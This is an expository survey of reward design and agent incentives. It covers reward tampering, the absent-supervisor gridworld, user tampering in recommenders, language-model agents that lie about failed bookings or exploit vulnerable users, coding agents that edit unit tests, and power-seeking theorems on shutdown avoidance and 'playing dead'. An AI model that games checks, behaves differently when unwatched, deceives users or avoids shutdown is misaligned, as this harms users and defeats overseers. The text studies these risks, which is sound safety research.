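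An agent that foresees such changes may try to prevent anyone from updating its model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this motive if it plans as though its current model will stay in use, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must still decode the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs can't include facts that can't be inferred from the history. The next section covers the diagrams Everitt and colleagues use to find such motives.

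Everitt and Hutter try to avoid writing the reward function by hand. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about what the designer values. For each state, it keeps one set of probabilities for the reward it will receive and another for the reward an accurate signal would give, based on its current beliefs about the designer's values. It considers only actions for which the two sets agree.

Suppose the chess program doesn't yet know which positions are wins, so it gives a win, a draw and a loss equal probability. An untampered sensor would then give 1 with probability 1/3. If the program rewires its sensor, it expects to receive 1 with near certainty. These probabilities differ, so the rule excludes rewiring, and the designer doesn't need to list forbidden actions. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent following this rule chooses actions for their effect on the world instead of their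 effect on the signal. Their analysis covers only a single decision, and they leave open how to reliably construct two sets of probabilities that agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Designers often learn a reward from people's judgements, for example by training a neural network to predict which of two recordings a person will prefer. If the recordings leave something out, collecting more judgements doesn't help, because the network only learns to predict more accurately what people think of the recordings.

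In the rug example, suppose a clean floor is worth 1 and a floor with any dirt, visible or hidden, is worth 0. A person who sees no dirt through the ceiling camera believes with probability b that the floor is clean, so they rate it b. The robot can also clean the floor and lift the rug to prove it to the camera, which takes another 0.08 in effort and raises the rating to 1. The table shows what each choice earns after subtracting effort.

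| Robot's choice | Rating if b = 0.9 | Rating if b = 0.5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the spill | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Clean and lift the rug | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If the person is trusting, the robot covers the spill and the person thinks it has done well. Suppose the designer fastens the spill-side edge of the rug so that the robot can't cover anything. If the person still has doubts, the robot cleans and then lifts the rug. The rating rises from 0.70 to 0.72, but the true value falls from 0.80 to 0.72 because the robot spends effort reassuring the person.

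A suspicious person does better here than a trusting one, because once b falls below 0.77, the robot earns more reward by proving that the floor is clean than by hiding the dirt. It helps if evaluators know what the robot could have hidden and assume the worst when it shows no proof. But this works only if the robot can prove its work with little effort, and many facts that a camera misses are hard to demonstrate.

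The agent may also influence the evaluator. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

### What trained agents have done

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to test whether agents tamper with their reward when they can. Ordinary simulators send the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, but REALab stores it in the simulated room as the distance between two blocks. An agent that moves a block changes its own reward. The true score, which the agent never sees, is only for evaluation.

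In one task, agents collect small apples worth 1 each. They can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Kumar and colleagues summarise how three types of agents behaved:

- An agent that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- An agent that learned to copy demonstrated actions collected apples and left the blocks alone, but scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator.
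- A third agent received advice on how good each action was in the long run and maximised this number one step at a time. It mostly collected apples, but when an apple brought it right next to a block, it picked the block up and carried it.

The last agent had no reason to cross the room to reach a block, because the journey didn't raise the number. The type of feedback therefore affected tampering, even though every agent could move the blocks. The experiment shows that trained agents can learn to tamper, but it doesn't show how often they would do so elsewhere, because the summary gives no tampering rates and moving a block is much easier than finding a flaw in a real sensor.

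It also bears on an objection to much of the theory in this section, which treats the reward as the agent's goal. During training, a reward acts more like a setting that controls how strongly each experience changes the agent. A robot that never tries the rug never earns anything for using it, and may learn to clean instead. An optimal policy for the reward would use the rug, but training doesn't have to produce that policy. On this view, asking what a reward "incentivises" can be misleading, and it is better to ask which behaviours the agent happens to try and training then strengthens.

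The objection weakens predictions about any particular trained system. But in REALab, the agents came across the blocks, and training on ordinary rewards strengthened the tampering. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental discovery to be more likely when the agent has to handle objects near the feedback mechanism, or when a single action can set off a long series of smaller ones. Training only on data collected in advance reduces the opportunities for discovery, although they expect most real systems to alternate between collecting data and learning.

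Coding agents can often edit the tests used to evaluate their code. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. If the reward counts passed tests, an agent can earn the same reward by weakening a test as by repairing the program.

They also describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer can block either trick after discovering it, but can't list every possible trick in advance.

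Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises, for example by keeping its policy close to a harmless starting policy or by stopping training early. They prove that, under mild conditions and with such a limit, some reward containing only a little information about the designer's wishes can produce better results than the starting policy. The theorem doesn't specify which reward to use or where to set the limit.

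## Does hiding an input from the agent remove an incentive?

Designers sometimes hide an input because they don't like what the agent would do with it. For example, a university may keep applicants' race from a program that predicts their grades. The aim is to remove an incentive rather than to improve performance. An agent can't respond to a variable it has no information about, but it may still gain by changing that variable.

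### Four questions about a variable

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward and a circle for any other variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

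In one of their examples, a program predicts how well applicants will do at university, and its reward is its accuracy. It receives each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. At this imaginary university, gender has no effect on grades, and race affects them only through the high school:

$$\text{race}\to\text{high school}\to\text{education}\to\text{grade}\to\text{accuracy}\leftarrow\text{predicted grade}$$

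Information links also run from gender and high school to the predicted grade, which is the program's decision. For any variable X, one can then ask four questions:

| Notion | Question | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent earn more if it knew X before deciding? | With a link from X to the decision added, an open path connects X to a reward that the decision affects |
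| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy make the decision depend on X? | With useless information links removed, arrows lead from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Could the agent earn more if it could set X? | With useless information links removed, arrows lead from X to the reward |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the reward by way of X? | Arrows lead from the decision through X to the reward |

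In the first test, a path can follow arrows in either direction. Knowing a variable closes any path through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it, as in "leak → wet floor ← mopping". Such a path stays closed until the agent knows the middle variable or one of its effects. Leaks and mopping are unrelated, but if the floor is wet and nobody has mopped, a leak becomes likely. The test treats the agent's decision and its other inputs as known. An information link is useless if its variable fails this test.

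Once the program has the high school as an input, the path from race to the grade is blocked, so race has no value of information. But race can still have a response incentive, because arrows lead from race through the high school to the prediction. Gender has neither, because using it doesn't improve the prediction.

An applicant's high school has value of control, because the program could predict more accurately if it could send everyone to the same school. But the program has no instrumental control incentive on the high school, because a prediction can't change where an applicant went. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) explains that value of information and value of control overstate an agent's incentives because they include things the agent can't do. For example, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program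 couldn't cause the resignation.

If a variable fails a test, the incentive can't exist. If it passes, the incentive exists for some choice of numbers, but perhaps not for the actual ones. The diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger. To draw them, the designer has to know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues prove their results for agents that make a single decision.

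The fourth test doesn't involve the arrows into the decision, so hiding an input from a single-decision agent can't remove an instrumental control incentive.

### Inputs that give the hidden variable away

Even if the designer only wants to stop the agent from responding to a variable, deleting it from the inputs may not be enough, because the agent may be able to infer it from another input, called a proxy.

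Suppose 80 per cent of applicants in group A and 20 per cent in group B went to school 1, whose students average 70 at university. The rest went to school 2, whose students average 60. A program that receives only the school predicts 70 or 60, so its predictions average 68 for group A and 62 for group B. Hiding the group doesn't change these predictions, because the group adds no information once the program knows the school.

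A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to race if it would have been the same had the applicant's race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense if and only if race has a response incentive. Without that incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but the trained program may have learned a different one.

In their example, also removing the high school from the inputs eliminates the response incentive on race. With the numbers above, the program then predicts 65 for everyone, which adds 25 to its mean squared error. Race also gains value of information, because the program no longer has the school. If someone later adds a postcode that reveals the group, the best predictions are 68 and 62 again, and the added error falls from 25 to 16. An earlier section suggested training a network to predict deleted inputs from the remaining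 ones. Doing the same for the hidden variable could expose such a proxy.

### A recommender that can't see its user's state

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items, one after the other, and earns 1 for each click. The user starts out neutral but may become hooked:

| | Clicks on a balanced item | Clicks on a provocative item |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hooked user | 0.1 | 0.9 |

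A provocative first item hooks the user with probability p, whether or not the user clicks it. Balanced items never hook the user, so showing two of them earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Starting with a provocative item costs 0.1 on the first click but may pay off on the second. If the agent sees whether the user is hooked, it can choose the better second item in each case and earns

$$0.4+0.9p+0.5(1-p)=0.9+0.4p.$$

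If it doesn't see this, it has to choose the same second item for everyone. For p above 1/9, the provocative item is the better choice, and the agent earns

$$0.4+0.9p+0.4(1-p)=0.8+0.5p.$$

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced items throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Provocative first, user's state visible | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Provocative first, user's state hidden | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Hiding users' state from the agent removes its incentive to hook them if p is between 0.25 and 0.4, so it works at p = 0.3 but not at p = 0.5. Below 0.25, hooking users doesn't increase the agent's return even when the agent sees their state, and above 0.4 it does even when the state is hidden.

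At p = 0.5, hiding the state also makes things worse for users who stay neutral. When the agent can observe the state, it switches these users to a balanced item, but when the state is hidden, it sends everyone a second provocative item.

The first item can change the user's state, which can affect the second click in two ways. The state can influence which second item the agent chooses, and hiding the state from the agent removes this effect. The state can also influence the click directly, even when it is hidden from the agent.

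The instrumental control incentive therefore remains even at p = 0.3, but the agent now gains by keeping the user neutral, because it shows a balanced second item, which a hooked user would click with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The graphical test shows that the agent can affect its reward through the user's state, but not which state it prefers or whether reaching that state is worth the reward given up to get there.

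If a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, hiding it from the agent completely removes the incentive to influence it. For example, a vacuuming robot could chalk a mark on the door of each room it has cleaned. If the robot can't see the marks and nobody else uses them, it has no reason to make them.

In a real recommender, the clicks themselves may be a proxy for the user's state. Suppose a provocative item can hook only users who click on it, and hooks three quarters of them. The overall probability is still 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. An agent that sees the first click but not the user's state can show a provocative second item only to users who clicked. It then earns

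$$0.4+0.4\,(0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.4)+0.6\times0.5=1.01.$$

This is more than 1, so the motive that hiding the state had removed is back.

### The absent supervisor

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, test whether an agent behaves differently when unsupervised. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. A shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30 only if a supervisor is present, which happens in a random half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time, so they also keep a true score, hidden from the agent, that applies the penalty whenever it crosses the tile, with or without the supervisor.

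Both deep reinforcement learning agents in the experiment learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the return for each route. The long way earns 41, and the shortcut earns 47 without the penalty or 17 with it. These figures show what hiding the supervisor would do to an optimal agent:

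| Supervisor present in | Supervisor visible | Supervisor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of episodes | Shortcut only when unwatched, true score 29 | Always the long way, true score 41 |
| 10% of episodes | Shortcut only when unwatched, true score 19.4 | Always the shortcut, true score 17 |

If the supervisor is present half the time, an agent that can't tell whether the supervisor is there earns an average of 32 from the shortcut, so the long way is better. If the supervisor is present less than 20 per cent of the time, the shortcut is better on average, and the agent takes it even when the supervisor is there. In that case, hiding the supervisor lowers the true score. At 10 per cent, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 60 to make the long way better.

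Hiding the supervisor may also be impossible. Leike and colleagues expect observations to unavoidably contain features that correlate with supervision. Current language models can sometimes recognise a test from the combination of its wording, files and tools, so the designer has no single feature to delete.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the grid without training them on it. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and a true score of 13.4, close to the 32 and 17 that an agent would get by always taking the shortcut. Hiding the supervisor from such a model would change little. However, the prompt didn't explain the rewards, so the models may have lacked information about the penalty.

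Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a true score of about 25. If the supervisor was there in half the episodes, always taking the shortcut would earn a visible reward of at most 32, so this model had probably learned to take the long way only when watched, like the agents from 2017. Its training run had not fully converged, however. In two of three runs, a model half that size reached a visible reward of about 25 and a true score of about 10, which is no better than always taking the shortcut.

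### Opinions that the agent never observes

In the recommender example, the designer could choose whether to show the agent the user's state. Real recommenders usually can't observe a user's opinions directly and have only records such as clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows that such a system can still have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

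In one example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions that the recommender doesn't observe therefore still affect clicks. Recommendations can also change opinions, so a recommendation can affect later clicks through the user's opinions.

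Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when an agent uses this path to earn more reward. Unlike input tampering, covered in the previous section, user tampering leaves the click record accurate and changes the person. To tell whether an agent does this, they compare its policy with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the two policies differ in any situation, the agent exploits user tampering.

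An experiment tested the idea with a simulated recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The agent receives only the number of recommendations and clicks for each source. It trains on five types of users, such as a "strong left" user who initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, a simplified version of an effect that researchers have found on social media.

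The Q-learning agent learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it tested how the user responded to left-wing and centrist articles. It then mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but polarised the user. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist, whose opinions it couldn't usefully change. The agent used the same three stages with four types of users that weren't in its training.

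A simple comparison policy chose at random for the first third and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much without a deliberate polarising stage, but repeated training runs still led to the polarising strategy. The simulation shows that hiding opinions doesn't prevent user tampering, but it can't show how common the problem is in real recommenders, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into it.

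Removing the click history as well would leave the agent with no record of which recommendations had worked. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this would defeat the purpose of using reinforcement learning.

### Recognising vulnerable users

Language models can infer a lot about a user from a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as taking drugs. Vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these desires, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. Each conversation included background information that implied what kind of person the user was.

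Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still did this when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so deleting that description wouldn't have been enough to prevent it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of hiding all information about the user. Suppose harmful advice gets a thumbs-up from 90 per cent of vulnerable users and 10 per cent of others, while good advice gets one from 30 per cent of vulnerable users and 70 per cent of others. The table shows the average approval if 2 per cent of users are vulnerable.

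| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Good advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Harmful advice for vulnerable users only | 70.4% |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart does best by giving everyone good advice. Targeting vulnerable users raises approval by only 1.2 percentage points, so a company that looked only at average approval might not notice the targeting. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users.

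Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. But hiding annotators' identities doesn't stop it from learning tricks that work on annotators in general.

In another of their settings, a booking assistant gets an error when it tries to buy a ticket, and the user can't see the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, which earned it positive feedback. This lie works on any user, so hiding information about the user from the assistant wouldn't help. Showing users the result of the booking attempt would remove the advantage of lying about it.

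Changing the training data had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed in conversations from safety datasets, but this didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when those conversations made up 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

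These experiments used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

### Changing the objective instead

If hiding an input doesn't remove the incentive, changing the reward may work. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts whether the user would have clicked on each item with their original opinions, so changing those opinions no longer affects the reward.

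In the two-item example, this removes the motive for every value of p. The predictor treats the user as neutral throughout, so starting with a provocative item earns at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while showing two balanced items earns 1. The agent can still see the user's state and still has an incentive to show items that the original user would like.

The result depends on how the designer trains the predictor. If the training data come from users who have already seen a provocative item, and half of them are hooked, the predicted click rate for another provocative item is 0.65. Starting with a provocative item then earns 0.4 + 0.65 = 1.05, and the incentive returns. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each item would get if the system offered it on its own.

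Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. If a user develops an interest in politics, a recommender that relies on their old preferences will keep showing them too little of it. Updating the predictor with the user's recent clicks would fix this, but those clicks also reflect how the recommender has changed the user. They consider separating the two kinds of change an open problem.

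A designer can also train the agent to optimize only for the next click. In the example, the agent then shows a neutral user a balanced item because a click is more likely (0.5 versus 0.4). Kasirzadeh and Evans propose something similar for a system that combines several models, in which the model representing the user's interests would be the only one not trained with reinforcement learning. But optimizing only for the next click removes only the incentive to change users to get later clicks. The therapy chatbot learned to exploit vulnerable users even though its conversations had only a single reply.

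Leike and colleagues suggest addressing the absent supervisor problem by penalising the agent in proportion to how much its actions reveal about whether the supervisor is there. This would work even if the agent can infer the supervisor's presence from other inputs. But always taking the shortcut reveals as little as always taking the long way, so a strong penalty would lead an optimal agent to the same choice as hiding the supervisor would, including the shortcut when supervision is rare.

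Gallego instead adds feedback about unwatched episodes. A language model plans its route, receives a warning for each step that the true score penalises but the visible reward doesn't, and writes itself rules for the next attempt. After three rounds of three episodes, Gemini 3 Flash took the long way in all three runs of the experiment, for a true score of 41. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median true score of 25, compared with 17 when it received no warnings. The method needs a monitor that accurately detects danger when the supervisor is away. In a separate test with Claude, false warnings on at least 20 per cent of the safe steps reduced the true score from 41 to 17, the same as taking the shortcut every time.

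## Can the way states are encoded make agents more likely to seek power?

The previous section was about incentives under one reward function. Other researchers have asked what agents would do under most possible reward functions. The answer depends on the state representation, because the number of possible reward functions depends on which states can be given different rewards.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour actions that keep more outcomes within reach. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single outcome, so most favour avoiding it.

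### Counting by swapping rewards

Suppose the vacuuming robot gives ten commands and then earns a reward that depends only on its final state. The first command either switches it off for good or keeps it on. If it stays on, the other nine move it left or right along a row of three rooms. It can therefore end in only one state if it switches off, but in any of three if it stays on.

A designer can assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to these four final states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or 75 per cent. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second.

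The proof pairs each reward function that favours switching off with one that favours staying on, by swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen". No two share a partner, so the reward functions that favour switching off can't be in the majority. The proof requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and irregular randomness in the environment can prevent such a match.

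The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. For any single state where such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man without its usual score. Being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost.

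They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here V*_R is the value of the state under the best policy for reward function R, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

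An action that leads to more power isn't necessarily more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power depends on how large the best rewards are on average, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on which action is best under each reward function.

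### What counts as a separate state

The next table shows the same robot with five different encodings. In the third row, the robot chooses which of nine messages its screen shows while it is off. In the last two rows, the state includes a log of the robot's commands. Each final state has a different reward.

| What the state records | Final states if off | Final states if on | Share of rearrangements that favour staying on |
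|---|---|---|---|
| The room, or "off" | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Only "on" or "off" | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The room, or the message on the screen | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Every command, even after shutdown | 512 | 512 | 50% |
| Every command until shutdown | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects using a larger version of the third row. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a big network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state could stand for a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states doesn't matter much,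 and we learn little about ordinary shutdown by counting states either.

The fourth row comes from another objection. Suppose a student writes about every action on a blog that nobody reads, and the model's state includes the blog. Every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so the states form a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If rewards are independent random numbers, all states at which the agent can still act have equal power, even though the blog affects nothing else.

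Such a tree can also arise by accident. A chatbot's state may be the full text of the conversation, including its own messages. If the chatbot can keep adding text after the customer leaves, no message reduces its later options.

Turner replies that analysts can't divide up states however they like, because the agent's actual encoding fixes the model. Once engineers have decided what the agent receives and which actions it can take, the environment determines how many states there are and how they connect. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" state is actually a vast number of states is therefore a claim about the program, and others can check it. If it were true, most reward functions would favour dying.

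Critics answered that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the engineers, who could encode Pac-Man with three states, "start", "caught" and "survived". Surviving would then have no advantage in the count. Turner accepts that the encoding needn't be unique, but argues that a prediction about a particular agent should use that agent's encoding. Engineers also have less freedom than the example suggests, because an agent with only those three states couldn't see the maze and would play badly.

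### What the log example shows

Turner and his main critic agreed that when the state includes a complete log, there is no particular action, not even staying on, that most reward functions over those states favour. They disagreed about whether this result is relevant to agents in the real world.

Turner pointed out that the log has to keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. A security camera wouldn't do this, because a robot that is off makes no new choices to film. The camera case is the last row of the table, where staying on has an overwhelming advantage. The critic replied that an agent can become powerless without being destroyed. A robot locked in a box can still make choices that leave traces inside the box. And if the world is deterministic and its past can be worked out from its present, every state contains a nearly complete log. The critic found it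 implausible that such a small part of the world could make survival useless for most goals.

Much of the disagreement is about which reward functions to count. If the designer assigns rewards to the original four final states and ignores the log, 75 per cent of the rearrangements still favour staying on. The share falls to 50 per cent only if each of the 1,024 logs can have its own reward, and few designers would write such a reward function. The critic proposed giving simple reward functions more weight. Turner noted that some rewards based on the log are simple too, such as a reward of 1 if the log begins with a certain sequence of commands.

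The encoding therefore doesn't determine the tendency to seek power by itself. This also helps with Dreamland, because if the reward depends only on whether the agent is there, the whole network counts as one state, however many states the encoding contains. But an analyst then has to know which differences between states affect the reward.

### Rewards that depend on features

Designers usually compute rewards from features, such as dots eaten or goals scored, because they can't choose a separate number for each of a trillion states. Turner illustrates the effect with a small gridworld. The agent starts between two branches. The left branch has two places to stop and contains a triangle, while the right branch has three places to stop and contains a circle and a star.

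If each place has its own reward, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the permuted variants of any reward function favour going right. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. If the three shapes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six variants:

| Triangle | Circle | Star | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
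| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six variants. In general, for each variant that favours the triangle, swapping the triangle with the circle gives one variant that favours going right, and swapping it with the star gives another. The guarantee therefore rises from one half to two thirds, even though this reward distinguishes fewer states.

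Other features weaken the tendency. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, half of the variants favour dying, as in the second row of the robot table. If every state had its own reward, the variants that favour survival might outnumber those that favour dying by 1,000 to 1.

The theorem can fail to apply when states are encoded as coordinates. Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and its reward is ax + by, where x and y are its coordinates. If going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and beyond, swapping a and b turns any reward that favours up into one that favours right, so at least half of the variants favour right. Now suppose the left path leads through (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), and the right path leads through (1, 0) to (1, 1). With a = b = −1, the agent earns 2 per step at the end of the left path and −2 at the end of the right one. Swapping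 two equal weights changes nothing, so every variant favours left.

The theorem doesn't cover the apparent symmetry between the two paths, because it only allows swaps, and turning one path into the other requires changing the signs of the coordinates. A symmetry between states carries over to their features if swapping the states and then computing their features gives the same result as computing the features and then swapping them.

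The swapped reward also has to be one that a designer might plausibly use. Turner considers agents trained on the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources they hold at the end. An agent with a positive weight on some resource learns to gather it. If all plausible weights are negative, agents learn to throw their resources away, and swapping the weights never produces a positive one. But if the starting stock is huge, an agent might first build more infrastructure or cripple its opponent so that it can get rid of everything.

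### From possible rewards to trained agents

The original theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to other ways of making decisions, including choices informed by learning. For example, if one option leads to one outcome and another leads to two, the agent favours the option with two outcomes under two thirds of the permutations of the outcomes' utilities, whether it picks the best outcome, the worst, or any that is good enough.

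*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the same approach to goals that an agent might learn in training. As with plausible rewards, the argument requires that permuted goals also belong to the set being considered.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replaces rewards for each state with preferences over final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney also treats every permutation of preferences as equally likely, so the results still depend on what counts as a separate outcome.

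Thorstad's deeper objection is that a permutation doesn't show what training is likely to produce. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more criminal permutations, but neither change makes the original person more dangerous. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may be hard to find a permutation that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concludes that the theorems don't show that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems will inevitably seek power.

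As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, an objection covered in an earlier section. He still thinks the theorems may apply to goals that a network represents internally and uses for planning. But the relevant states would then be the ones the network distinguishes, so the designer's encoding would no longer be enough to count them.

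A designer who has already chosen a reward function doesn't need to count how many others favour staying on. Adding nine screen messages reduces the share that do, but if the chosen reward ignores the messages, the robot's best policy stays the same. The designer learns more by checking whether the robot shuts down when it should under that policy, and whether small changes to the environment would alter this.

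*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies such changes with a bisimulation metric. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it doesn't "play dead". Splitting one state into two that behave alike is a small change under this metric, even if it greatly changes the count of reward functions.

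An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but can leave it later. For the robot, this could be a standby mode from which it can wake itself. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change, as measured by the metric, and still result in a policy that never shuts down. An engineer who merges similar states should therefore keep "off" and "standby" separate, even if the distance between them is well within the tolerance.

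## Do learned or machine-written representations remove the designer's risks?

In most of the examples so far, a person wrote φ and could therefore merge the wrong states. A neural network can also learn φ, or a language model can write the code for it. The designer then makes fewer decisions about individual features but still has to decide what makes one φ better than another.

### The dispute over hand-built features

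Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems. He observes that adding such knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from methods that put more computation into search and learning. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In computer vision, deep neural networks have replaced hand-written detectors for edges and other shapes.

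According to Sutton, researchers plan as if the available computation were fixed, although computation keeps getting cheaper. He also thinks the world is too complex to describe by hand. He says the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us", and he would build in only general methods for that search.

Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), calling it myopic to count only the human ingenuity that a method saves and ignore the ingenuity it requires elsewhere. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) takes his point to be that search and learning succeed because of design choices people make. Sutton's vision example partly supports this, because he notes that modern networks still use convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so its designers have built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever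 it appears.

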